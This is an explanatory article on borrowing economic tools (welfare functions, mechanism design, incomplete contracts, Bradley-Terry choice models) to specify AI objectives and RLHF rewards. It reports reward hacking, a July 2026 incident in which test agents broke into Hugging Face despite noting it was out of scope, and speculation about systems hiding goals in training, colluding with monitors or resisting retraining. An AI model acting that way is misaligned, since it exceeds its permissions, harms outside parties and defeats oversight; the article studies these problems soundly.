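# Economics and social science as tools for specifying and aligning AI objectives

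## AI objectives and the economic ideas used to set them

An AI system's objective is what its designers build or train it to achieve, as they write it down or measure it. A chess program's objective is easy to specify because the rules of chess define winning. A chatbot that drafts letters, answers medical questions and argues about politics has no such rules, so its designers have to decide what a good answer is and express that decision in a form that training can use. AI alignment studies how to do this so that AI systems act in line with what people intend and value.

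Economists and other social scientists worked on parts of the problem long before there were AI systems to align. They have studied how to tell what people want, how to measure how well someone's life is going, how a group should choose when its members disagree, and how an employer can get good work from someone she cannot watch. AI researchers have since built some of the answers into working systems, for example as reward functions, ranking formulas and penalties.

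### From a wish to a trained system

A designer can start from a written specification, which describes in ordinary language how the system should behave and which principle takes priority when two conflict. She can program a reward, a number that the system is trained to maximize, such as points in a game or clicks on a news feed. Or she can show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and infer a reward from their answers. Developers usually use some mixture of these methods for large language models.

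The case for asking people rests on an asymmetry. Nobody can list everything a good chatbot should do, but most people can tell a good answer from a bad one when they see both, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this in four steps:

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, and have it produce several answers to each of many prompts.
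2. Labellers, the people who supply the judgements, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second learned function, which gives any answer a score that predicts how highly people would rate it.
4. Developers train the language model to give answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The result is a policy, a mapping from prompts to answers.

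The third step involves a good deal of guesswork, because the reward model has to generalize from a tiny share of possible answers, from prompts that someone picked, and from labellers who are a small sample of the people who will use the system. Halpern and colleagues add that the fourth step can magnify mistakes made in the third. If developers set a low penalty for drifting, a small difference in score between two answers can move a large amount of probability from one to the other.

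The standard method also assumes that labellers are interchangeable. If six out of ten prefer a blunt answer and four a gentle one, it treats the split as noise around one true verdict, though the ten people may want different things. A written specification does not avoid this problem. In Constitutional AI, a method in which a list of principles guides a model that judges outputs, someone has to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them. Halpern and colleagues regard that as the same pooling of preferences, applied to principles instead of answers.

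Whichever route designers take, they end up with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for. For example, a coding model hacks its reward when it writes special cases to pass the tests without solving the problem. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) considers software that matches unemployed people to vacancies and is rewarded for the share of proposed matches that end in a job. If job seekers lose benefits when they refuse a match, the software can raise its score by steering them into work they are overqualified for. This may reduce their skills and wages, which the reward does not measure.

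### Utility and what choices reveal

Utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome. If Ana likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so would 30, 7 and 1 as long as only the order matters. Preferences can be represented this way only if, among other conditions, they are complete (Ana can compare any two drinks) and contain no cycles (she doesn't prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea). Real people violate both conditions.

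Economists can't observe utility directly, so they usually infer it from behaviour. This approach, called revealed preference, uses what people choose as evidence of what they want. If Ana chooses tea over another drink, economists infer that she prefers tea. Kasy shows how to express such preferences in money. If a person is indifferent between two apples and 3 euros, the apples are worth 3 euros to her, and with enough observed choices an economist can price far larger changes in the same way. RLHF similarly uses a labeller's click as evidence of what the labeller values.

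The method uses utility both as what people maximise when they choose and as the measure of what is good for them. The two differ whenever someone scrolls for an hour and wishes she hadn't.

### Ranking outcomes for more than one person

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, such as giving one of two colleagues a better chair without taking anything from the other. Hardly anyone objects to such changes, but most decisions that affect many people make somebody worse off.

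A social welfare function is a rule that combines everyone's utilities into one number, which makes it possible to rank outcomes even when some people lose. For example, two people might have utilities of 9 and 1 in one outcome, written (9,1), and 4 each in another, written (4,4). Neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, because moving in either direction makes someone worse off. Three common welfare functions rank them as follows.

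| Rule | (9,1) | (4,4) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 8 | (9,1) |
| Product of utilities | 9 | 16 | (4,4) |
| Smallest utility | 1 | 4 | (4,4) |

The sum is the utilitarian rule, under which a unit of utility counts the same whoever gets it. The smallest-utility rule, which economists call maximin or Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. The product lies between them. It weighs gains proportionally, so doubling someone's utility counts the same whether they start with 1 or 9.

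These rankings also depend on the units of each person's ratings. Suppose the second person had filled in the same questionnaire on a scale ten times as long, with no change in her life, so that the outcomes read (9,10) and (4,40). The sum now favors the second outcome (19 against 44) and the minimum favors the first (9 against 4), both reversals of their earlier rankings. Only the product keeps its old ranking, at 90 against 160, but it depends on where each person's zero lies. Adding up ratings from different people therefore involves a decision about units, even if the person adding them doesn't notice. Revealed preference can't settle that decision, as Kasy notes, because a person's choices carry no information about how her utility compares with anyone else's.

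Economists often evaluate small changes using welfare weights, which measure how much one more euro for one person counts relative to one more euro for another. A policy that is worth 5 euros to a rich man and costs a poor woman 3 euros passes if their euros count equally, but fails if hers counts for more than five-thirds as much as his. Kasy points out that one can also start with the policies a society has adopted and work out which weights would justify them, which shows whose interests carry power there. The same method would work on a ranking algorithm.

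### Rules that people can game, and rules that they can't

A social welfare function takes utilities as given. In practice, somebody has to report them, and people with a stake in the result may distort their reports.

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that maps what participants report or do to outcomes, payments or rewards. For example, an office might set its thermostat to the average of the temperatures its staff say they prefer. If three people prefer 18, 20 and 25 degrees and report honestly, the thermostat is set to 21. If the third person instead reports 37, it is set to 25, the temperature she prefers.

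A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting. The office could switch to the middle report instead of the average. The setting would then be 20, and the third person could claim to want 37 or 370 without moving it. By claiming something below 20 she would only make the room colder. (This holds as long as everyone likes settings better the closer they are to their own favourite.)

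Incentives matter for actions as well as reports. In the economics of delegation, the principal wants something done and the agent acts for her. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give an example in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. The agent can idle at no cost, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a large effort at a cost of 2. Idling brings the principal nothing. Moderate effort brings her a reward of 1 or 7 with equal probability, and large effort brings her 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. She can see the reward but not how much effort the agent made.

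If she pays 1 for the small success and 3 for the big one, moderate effort leaves the agent with 1 on average after costs, and large effort leaves him with two-thirds. He therefore makes the moderate effort, and her average profit is 2. If she pays 3 for the big success and nothing for the small one, both efforts leave him with one half. If he breaks ties in her favour, as is usually assumed, he makes the large effort and her average profit rises to 3.5. His tastes are the same in both cases, and she has changed only the payment for the small success.

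### Whose objective?

The agent in that example already has his own goals, whereas an AI designer makes the agent and so seems to have more control. Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw a similar contrast in *Aligned with Whom?*. Economists study how to give incentives to an agent whose goals are fixed, while AI alignment researchers study which goals to give the agent. But the paper also argues that this difference is smaller than it looks, because principals rely on incentives when they cannot rewrite the agent, and programmers too have only partial control over their materials. RLHF supports this argument. A developer cannot write a goal directly into a large language model, so she rewards its outputs and sees what behaviour develops, much as an employer does with incentives.

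Korinek and Balwit's main distinction is between direct and social alignment, which differ in who the principal is. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever its effects on other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected. The difference between the two comes from externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

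Korinek and Balwit use two similar examples to distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. In both, Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network, and political polarization rises. In the first, Mark is dismayed by the polarization. He had set too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. In the second, he learns of the polarization and carries on. The system is doing what its operator wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering might fix the first failure but won't fix the second, which is why Korinek and Balwit assign social alignment largely to governance, meaning laws, norms and markets. They don't ask that externalities fall to zero. A system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having if it creates enough value, provided that the job losses have been taken into account.

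Kasy argues that AI systems maximise a single measurable objective, while the people they affect have many conflicting objectives, so almost any deployment has winners and losers. Judging a deployment requires deciding who counts, how to measure each person's welfare, and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Kasy uses a social welfare function, which makes all three choices explicit, whereas they are left implicit in an engagement target.

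Kasy contrasts this with the tests of algorithmic fairness that computer scientists commonly use. One such test, predictive parity, requires that the people an algorithm selects have the same average merit in every group. A firm that could predict perfectly which applicants would be profitable, and hired exactly those, would pass however unequal the resulting distribution of jobs and income. Kasy objects that the test defines merit as the firm's profit, whereas a welfare function would measure how the hiring rule affects people's lives.

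This programme faces several objections, some of them raised by Kasy and by Korinek and Balwit themselves. The framework is based on consequences for individuals, which excludes the libertarian view that an outcome is just if it came about through voluntary exchange, and fits badly with duties that hold regardless of results. A bad welfare function does harm even when it is imposed with good intentions. A welfare function also presupposes that society can rank every option, but voting theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any acceptable procedure will always produce such a ranking.

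Korinek and Balwit reply to the last point by proposing a weaker requirement. People who can't agree on a full ranking may still agree that A is better than B and better than C, and a system counts as socially aligned if it never acts against the rankings people generally agree on. This seems right for flagrant cases, such as systems that cause deaths. It helps little with questions on which labellers split six to four, and larger groups have more such questions.

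Kasy argues that measurement sets a further limit, because an optimising system ignores whatever its designers fail to measure, and this problem gets worse as the system gets better at optimising. Inferring the reward from human behaviour can correct the weights on things the designers measure but cannot add what they have left out. He concludes that some settings should not have powerful optimisers at all, and that the choice of objectives needs democratic control because profit-seeking firms won't choose socially good ones unprompted. A reader can accept the welfare function as a method of accounting and still dispute the second conclusion, which depends on a view of how firms behave.

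### Five jobs for the borrowed frameworks

Suppose a company wants its news feed to leave users better off. It first has to state that target precisely, and economists offer the theory of incomplete contracts and the welfare functions of tax theory to help. Then it has to measure well-being, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists and political scientists have long experience of building and validating questionnaires for such constructs. Users will disagree about what a good feed looks like, so the company also has to combine their views, using a statistical model of choice or a voting rule.

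Training may fail to achieve even a well-chosen objective. Publishers and users with a stake in how a system ranks content may give biased feedback, and the model will exploit any shortcut that increases its reward. Mechanism design, scoring rules for honest forecasts, and the economics of deterrence all address how to give the model, or those reporting information to it, incentives to serve the objective. The last step is to check the trained model, since its choices may reveal preferences different from those its developers intended. Experimental economists have decades of experience eliciting preferences from subjects whose self-reports are unreliable.

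Keeping these jobs separate is useful because success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a feed can use a well-validated measure of well-being but still have a voting rule that lets a small organised group decide the ranking.

### Who works on this

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. Economic theory and game theory have been among the project's research areas since August 2025, when UK AISI published *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*. The current version of the agenda, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, has four parts. Information design concerns what a strategic AI system would choose to disclose, and how to get it to disclose more. Robust mechanism design is the search for safety arrangements that still work if the system can do things nobody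 foresaw. Work on bounded rationality covers how powerful but limited reasoners will behave. The fourth part deals with collusion, for instance between an AI system and another that is supposed to monitor it.

The open problems in the agenda show where the economics must change to fit AI systems. A theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll supports using the simplest possible contract, a fixed share of the proceeds, when the principal does not know everything the agent can do. In the example of the three efforts, such a contract earns the principal at most 3, compared with 3.5 for the best one, but it protects the principal against actions it didn't know the agent could take. The theorem assumes, however, that none of the agent's possible actions would badly harm the principal. UK AISI doesn't want to assume this of an AI system, and asks what the best arrangement is without that assumption.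 Unlike the senders of information in most economic models, an AI system can also have its goals altered by training in response to what it does, so a system that knows it is in training may have a reason to hide them.

The project's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects across all its research areas, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer in its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to the project's own page, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

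Universities have begun to teach the subject too. Northwestern's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, a course for doctoral students in computer science, covers RLHF using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Roth, a computer scientist who works on game theory and mechanism design, is teaching a course on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment at the University of Pennsylvania in the autumn of 2026.

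## Reward functions as incomplete contracts

An employer would have little trouble with her staff if she could write down what every possible action is worth to her in every situation and pay them accordingly. Economists call such an agreement a complete contingent contract, and nobody can write one for a real job. A reward function has the same form, since it assigns a number to each combination of situation and action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. They regard a wrong reward as routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for it.

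OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Ordinary contracts have similar gaps. A farmer's seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

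### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Economists give several reasons why contracts are incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each of them to a problem in reward design.

| Why contracts have gaps | The match in reward design |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting cost time and money | So does engineering a more detailed reward |
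| Courts can't verify some facts, and words can't describe others clearly | Nobody yet knows how to make a system learn some rewards |
| The parties expect to renegotiate once they know more | Designers expect to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to settle what they left open | Designers expect a third party to settle it |
| One side leaves something out to gain an advantage | Designers withhold information, or a system protects its current reward |

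Some of these gaps are deliberate. Two firms that expect to know more in a year may prefer a short contract now and a new negotiation later. A developer may likewise release a system with a rough reward function and revise the function later, but she has to weigh what she could learn by waiting against the harm the rough version might cause.

The analogy between reward functions and contracts is weakest for strategic behaviour, because a designer doesn't bargain with a machine over its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer two analogues to such behaviour. A designer may hide from a network whether its data came from a simulation, because the network then handles real data better. And a powerful future system that predicted a change to its reward function might withhold information to prevent the change.

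### How people manage with incomplete contracts

Suppose a mover is paid a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks around this one because she knows that if she broke it, her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, other people would hear about it, and she would feel bad. A robot with the same reward per box knocks the vase over, because its reward function has no penalty for doing so.

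Lawyers would say that the mover's contract contains an implied term about breaking things. Courts and shared norms supply such terms, and both sides know this when they sign. The employer can rely on the mover's common sense about vases, and the mover knows she won't have to finish the job if the employer locks her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that this outside support makes incomplete contracts workable, and that AI systems will need something like it.

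A general penalty for changing anything in the room would not suit every situation. The boxes may hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody would mind a broken vase, or the patients may believe that the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and treat that prediction as a penalty, much as guilt works in people. They consider writing in a list of norms as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Predicting what a community would condemn differs from learning what each person prefers, because a norm is a pattern in how a group behaves.

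An incident in July 2026 bears on both halves of the proposal. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An opinion article in Social Europe quotes from the agents' written reasoning. In one passage, the agents describe an attack on external infrastructure as "outside intended scope", then conclude that they should continue because the task was impossible and their peers were doing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. If the written reasoning accurately reflects how the agents made their decision, they correctly identified the implied term but the consequences of breaking it were not enough to deter them, so a better ability to predict norms would not have helped.

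Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to large language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. A rule such as "no harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful, and a model that suggests a bar for the evening may be recommending something illegal where the user lives. They propose filling such gaps with social norms, welfare economics and written principles, and leave the technical work to others. They also warn against taking the contract metaphor too far, because completing a contract takes for granted who the parties are, and in AI that usually means the designer. They would rather have the people affected help decide what a model should aim for.

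### Strong pay for one task out of two

Some gaps in a contract remain because nobody can measure what is missing. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 model that when an agent has several tasks, some easier to measure than others, pay for a measured task can draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount, this can be a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary, because bonuses for test scores would lead them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving.

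The effect can be large. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between speed, which his employer can measure, and care, which she can't. The value of his work is the square root of the product of the two. If she pays only for speed, and he is interested only in pay, he puts all ten hours into speed and the value is √(10 × 0) = 0. If she pays a flat wage and asks for an even split, he has no reason to refuse, and the value is √(5 × 5) = 5, the highest any split can produce.

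Most workers care about both the value of their work and the money, so suppose the worker maximises *p* × (hours on speed) + (value), where *p* is the strength of the pay for speed. With no such pay, he splits his time evenly and the value is 5. At *p* = 3/4, he spends 8 hours on speed and 2 on care, and the value drops to 4. At *p* = 4/3, he spends 9 hours on speed and 1 on care, and the value is 3. In general, the value is 5/√(1 + *p*²), which falls towards zero as the pay gets stronger.

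Strong incentives on one measure can be worse than weak ones, or none. This result depends on two features of the example. First, the worker puts in ten hours however he is paid. If he would stay at home without pay for results, his employer would have to accept some distortion to get any work at all. Second, speed is worthless without care. If the value were the sum of the hours spent on each, every split would give 10 and paying for speed would do no damage.

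The tasks also compete for the same hours. Economists call tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes effort on the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares this with how the qualities of an AI system's output depend on one another. When tasks are complements, paying for the measured one can also improve the unmeasured one.

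The same numbers illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the employer looks at past workers who spent between one and five hours on speed. The value of their work rises from 3 to 5 as speed increases, so speed looks like an excellent measure of good work. Once she pays for speed, her workers spend more than five hours on it, and further increases in speed reduce the value of their work.

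Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. Designers can fairly easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they have trouble rewarding it for accommodating other drivers. They may therefore need to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, even though they can measure it well. Sometimes they should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

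*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tries to make such predictions quantitative. Its AI system follows partly the score and partly what the developer really wants, like the worker who puts some weight on each. For each quality of the output, a distortion index divides the quality's weight in the system's behaviour by its weight for the developer. Suppose the score and the true goal influence behaviour equally. A quality that the score weights correctly then has an index of 1. If the score gives pleasing the user three times its proper weight, the index for pleasing is 2, and the system flatters. A quality that the score ignores has an index of one half. Developers can often compute these indices before release, because they can calculate how a reward model's score responds to each quality. Employers can rarely do this with a human supervisor's impressions.

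Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 things to check and twenty give at least 210. The share that developers can check shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

These are theoretical results without experiments, and one step looks doubtful. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But a score equal to the square root of speed times care is also a single number, and a worker paid by it would split his time evenly between the two. How he divides his effort depends on which qualities the score responds to and by how much. Their most alarming claim, which they present as a conjecture, is that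 a sufficiently capable system would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad outcomes can get when an objective omits something people care about. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. She can include only J of the attributes in a machine's objective, where J is smaller than L. The machine then changes the world step by step to raise that objective as high as possible.

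If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest possible level might still be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Pick any level of utility, however low. The machine will eventually push the person below it, whichever attributes she included and whatever method the machine uses, provided that two conditions hold:

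1. Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure this: the more there is of an attribute, the less a further increase is worth compared with the resources it uses up.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Without the first condition, there is some incomplete objective that a machine could pursue forever while utility keeps returning to a certain level.

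Their illustration is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety, and the well-being of the community. The designer wants to maximize the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. A machine that takes resources evenly from the other two can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a total of 20. It then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. Anyone who stopped watching when all four were at 5 would think the objective was working. The damage here is limited because pushing variety or well-being below zero frees no more resources. In the theorem, the machine can keep freeing resources by pushing an omitted attribute further down.

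Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the attributes omitted from its objective exactly as they are, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. But the designer then has to protect a long list of things that she couldn't write down.

The other remedy is to let the designer revise the objective as the world changes. This isn't enough on its own, because the machine could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before she reacts. Her only safe move would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine wastes no resources. The designer should then include whichever attributes currently give her the most utility for the resources they use. In the feed, these are revenue and engagement quality while they are at 3, and she should stop or change the objective once they equal the rest.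 This works if the machine changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up and doesn't interfere with her revisions. The two remedies together lead to the best possible state when, at each step, she includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest returns and the machine holds everything else fixed.

The theorem is about a machine that optimises without limit. Developers usually stop optimising well before that extreme, and the penalty for drifting from the original model also limits optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several papers that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard against wrong objectives.

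An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give a little credit for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. A system that maximises its average reward may then stay at that step permanently. In the paper's main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but then keeps the system in an ordinary state for a very long time, which lowers its average.

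### Choosing a reward for the behaviour it produces

A pay scheme has to produce the behaviour the employer wants, but it doesn't have to mirror what she values. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm for language models. It treats alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The leader chooses the reward, and the language model responds by maximising that reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty is analogous to a worker's cost of effort.

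Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values these answers at 1 and 2. With a penalty of standard strength, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the developers use the user's own values as rewards, the probability of the neutral answer rises only to 23%, and her average utility is 1.23. If they use rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the probability rises to 69% and her average utility to 1.69. Exaggerating her preference serves her better than reporting it accurately because the model starts out biased in the other direction.

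Unlimited exaggeration would pull the model so far from its starting point that it might produce high-scoring nonsense. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward, and prove that the best capped reward gives the full amount to answers above a certain threshold of utility and zero to answers below it. The right threshold for each prompt equals the average utility of the model's answers once it has adapted to that reward. In the political example, with a cap of 3, the threshold is 1.69. In practice, they estimate the threshold from ten sampled answers and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve, so that a small error near the threshold doesn't flip the reward.

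The method was tested on two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, steering their answers as they wrote them instead of retraining them. The steering used ARGS, a technique that scores the most likely next words and picks among them. The table gives the average scores from a reward model that stands in for the user. HH-RLHF and SHP are public collections of human preferences.

| Model and prompts | No steering | Unshaped reward | Shaped reward |
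|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Steering itself produces most of the improvement, and shaping adds a smaller but consistent amount. With a second steering technique, shaping raised the Qwen model's scores from 3.09 to 3.23 and from 3.10 to 3.37. Wang and colleagues left out the Llama results for that technique because, even before shaping, the technique didn't beat the unsteered model.

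The reward model that produced these scores was also used for steering, so GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts as a check. It rated the shaped answers as better or equal in about 67% of comparisons with the unshaped method, and in 70% and 67% of comparisons with two simpler ways of rescaling rewards. Because ties count as successes, a method with no advantage would score above 50%.

The algorithm assumes the user's utility is known. It finds a good incentive for an objective that somebody has already written down. If the reward model omits something the user cares about, the shaped reward will omit it too.

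### Contracts for actions nobody foresaw

Carroll proved in 2015 that paying an agent a fixed share of the proceeds gives a principal the best guarantee when the agent may have actions she doesn't know about. For example, the agent introduced earlier can make a moderate effort that costs him 1 and brings in 4 on average, or a large effort that costs 2 and brings in 6. If he gets half of the proceeds, either effort leaves him with 1 on average after subtracting its cost.

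Now suppose he discovers another action. He will choose it only if it leaves him with at least 1, so his half of the proceeds must average at least 1. Her half is just as large, so she can be sure of averaging at least 1 too, without knowing anything about the action.

The contract that earned her the most in the earlier example, which pays him 3 for the big success and nothing otherwise, protects her less than a half share does. It leaves him with only 0.5, so he would switch to a costless trick that brings in 7 one time in five and nothing the rest of the time. He would then get 0.6 on average, and her average profit would fall from 3.5 to 0.8. With a half share he would ignore the trick, because it would leave him with 0.7 instead of 1.

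All this assumes that the proceeds can't fall below zero. Suppose the unforeseen action has a 90% chance of bringing in 10 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. The agent shares in the gains, but in the model the principal can't charge him for losses. On average, he gets 4.5 and she loses more than 95. UK AISI gives corporate sabotage as an example of a case the theorem doesn't cover. Assuming that proceeds can't be negative may be reasonable for a salesman on commission, but it is much harder to defend for an AI system with access to computers and the internet, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

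Unlike Carroll's principal, developers can make a reward as negative as they like. But a penalty affects training only if the harmful action occurs during training and is detected.

### Changing the agent instead of the pay

Like Korinek and Balwit, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish giving an agent incentives from choosing its goals. In principle, a designer and her system share a goal because she sets it. In practice, the system gets the goal that the stated reward expresses, and once training has begun, any gap between that goal and what she wants creates a conflict of interest. The boat that went in circles was in conflict with its designers in this sense, although it was not scheming.

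LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes more sharply between workers, who have their own values, and AI systems, which have only the objectives that people program into them. In economics, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. An employer who knows everything her worker knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish worker serve her interests, and a loyal worker can still do the wrong thing if he and his employer have different information. With AI, a badly specified objective is enough to cause problems.

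LaCroix adds that a system can be well aligned with one group and badly aligned with another. Predictive policing software, for example, uses past arrests as a proxy for crime. Heavily policed areas have more arrests, so the software sends more police there, and the residents have the least power to correct the software. He concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. The example supports him on the choice of principals, though arrest data would be a poor proxy whoever was in charge.

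His view that developers program an AI system's values fits a boat-racing reward better than a large language model, whose goals nobody can write in directly. A developer who dislikes how her model behaves can retrain it, but only with another reward function, which will have its own gaps.

Reward also differs from pay. A worker wants money before he sees the contract, whereas in training the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model, and the model need not know about it or want it. The multitask result still holds, because it requires only that behaviour shifts towards whatever scores well. Carroll's guarantee is less secure, because it relies on the agent never settling for less than the best action the principal knows about, and a half-trained system may well settle for less.

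Another remedy from economics is to sell the firm to its manager, who then keeps all the profit and so has every reason to run it well. Developers can't simply copy this, because the equivalent would be to give an AI system the complete human utility function, which nobody can write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, such as rewarding a photo-tagging system partly for its effects on advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity. An offensive label would then affect the reward even if nobody had thought to forbid it. This reward would cover more of what the company cares about, but it would still omit harm to people whose complaints don't affect the company.

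The employment analogy would be closer if AI systems could resist retraining. An employer who wants to change a contract has to offer the worker something in return, and the terms of the old contract determine how much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should choose the first reward with later changes in mind. One option is to build a system that treats its reward as an estimate of what people want. Such a system has a reason to accept correction, because each correction improves the estimate.

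## Choice models that turn comparisons into a reward

In RLHF, developers estimate what people want by fitting a reward model to labellers' choices. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed this method over the last century, mostly to study crimes, foods and commuting.

### From Thurstone to the reward model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that when someone compares two things, each makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, and she picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. Their typical strengths are far apart if she picks the same one 95% of the time, and close if she picks it 55% of the time. This let Thurstone place items on a scale using only choices between pairs, as he did for the seriousness of crimes.

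The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that a person's impressions of an item vary along a normal curve. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler rule in 1952, in which each item has a positive strength and wins with a probability equal to its share of the pair's total. An item of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, extended the rule in 1959 to choices among any number of options. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden connected it to utility and used it to study how people travel to work.

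Economists call McFadden's version a random utility model. A person gets utility *u*(a) from option a, plus some random noise, and picks the option with the highest total. The noise covers her mood, her lapses of attention and anything else the researcher hasn't measured. If it is independent across options and follows a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, then

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*u*(a) − *u*(b)))).

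This is Bradley and Terry's rule, with exp(*u*) as the strength. Equal utilities give a 50% win rate. A 75% win rate implies a utility gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1, and a 90% win rate implies about 2.2. The frequency of choices therefore reveals the size of the gap, while a single choice reveals only the order. Observed choices can also contradict the model. If *a* beats *b* 75% of the time and *b* beats *c* 75% of the time, the gaps add up to 2.2, so *a* should beat *c* 90% of the time.

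Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The likelihood is the product, over all comparisons, of 1/(1 + exp(−(*u*(winner) − *u*(loser)))). Suppose 75 out of 100 labellers prefer a to b. The logarithm of the likelihood is −69.3 if the gap *u*(a) − *u*(b) is 0, −56.2 if it is 1.1, and −79.9 if it is 3. A gap of 3 fits worse than no gap because it gives each of the 25 choices of b a probability of only about 5%.

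In a reward model, a neural network computes *u* from the text of the prompt and the answer, so each comparison also shifts the scores of answers that nobody compared. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores because an answer that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score.

### What the choices leave open

Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. Labellers usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. This does little harm in training, because the ideal policy also depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. But the comparisons don't show whether the best answer to a medical question does more good than the best answer to a cooking question, or whether either is good enough to send.

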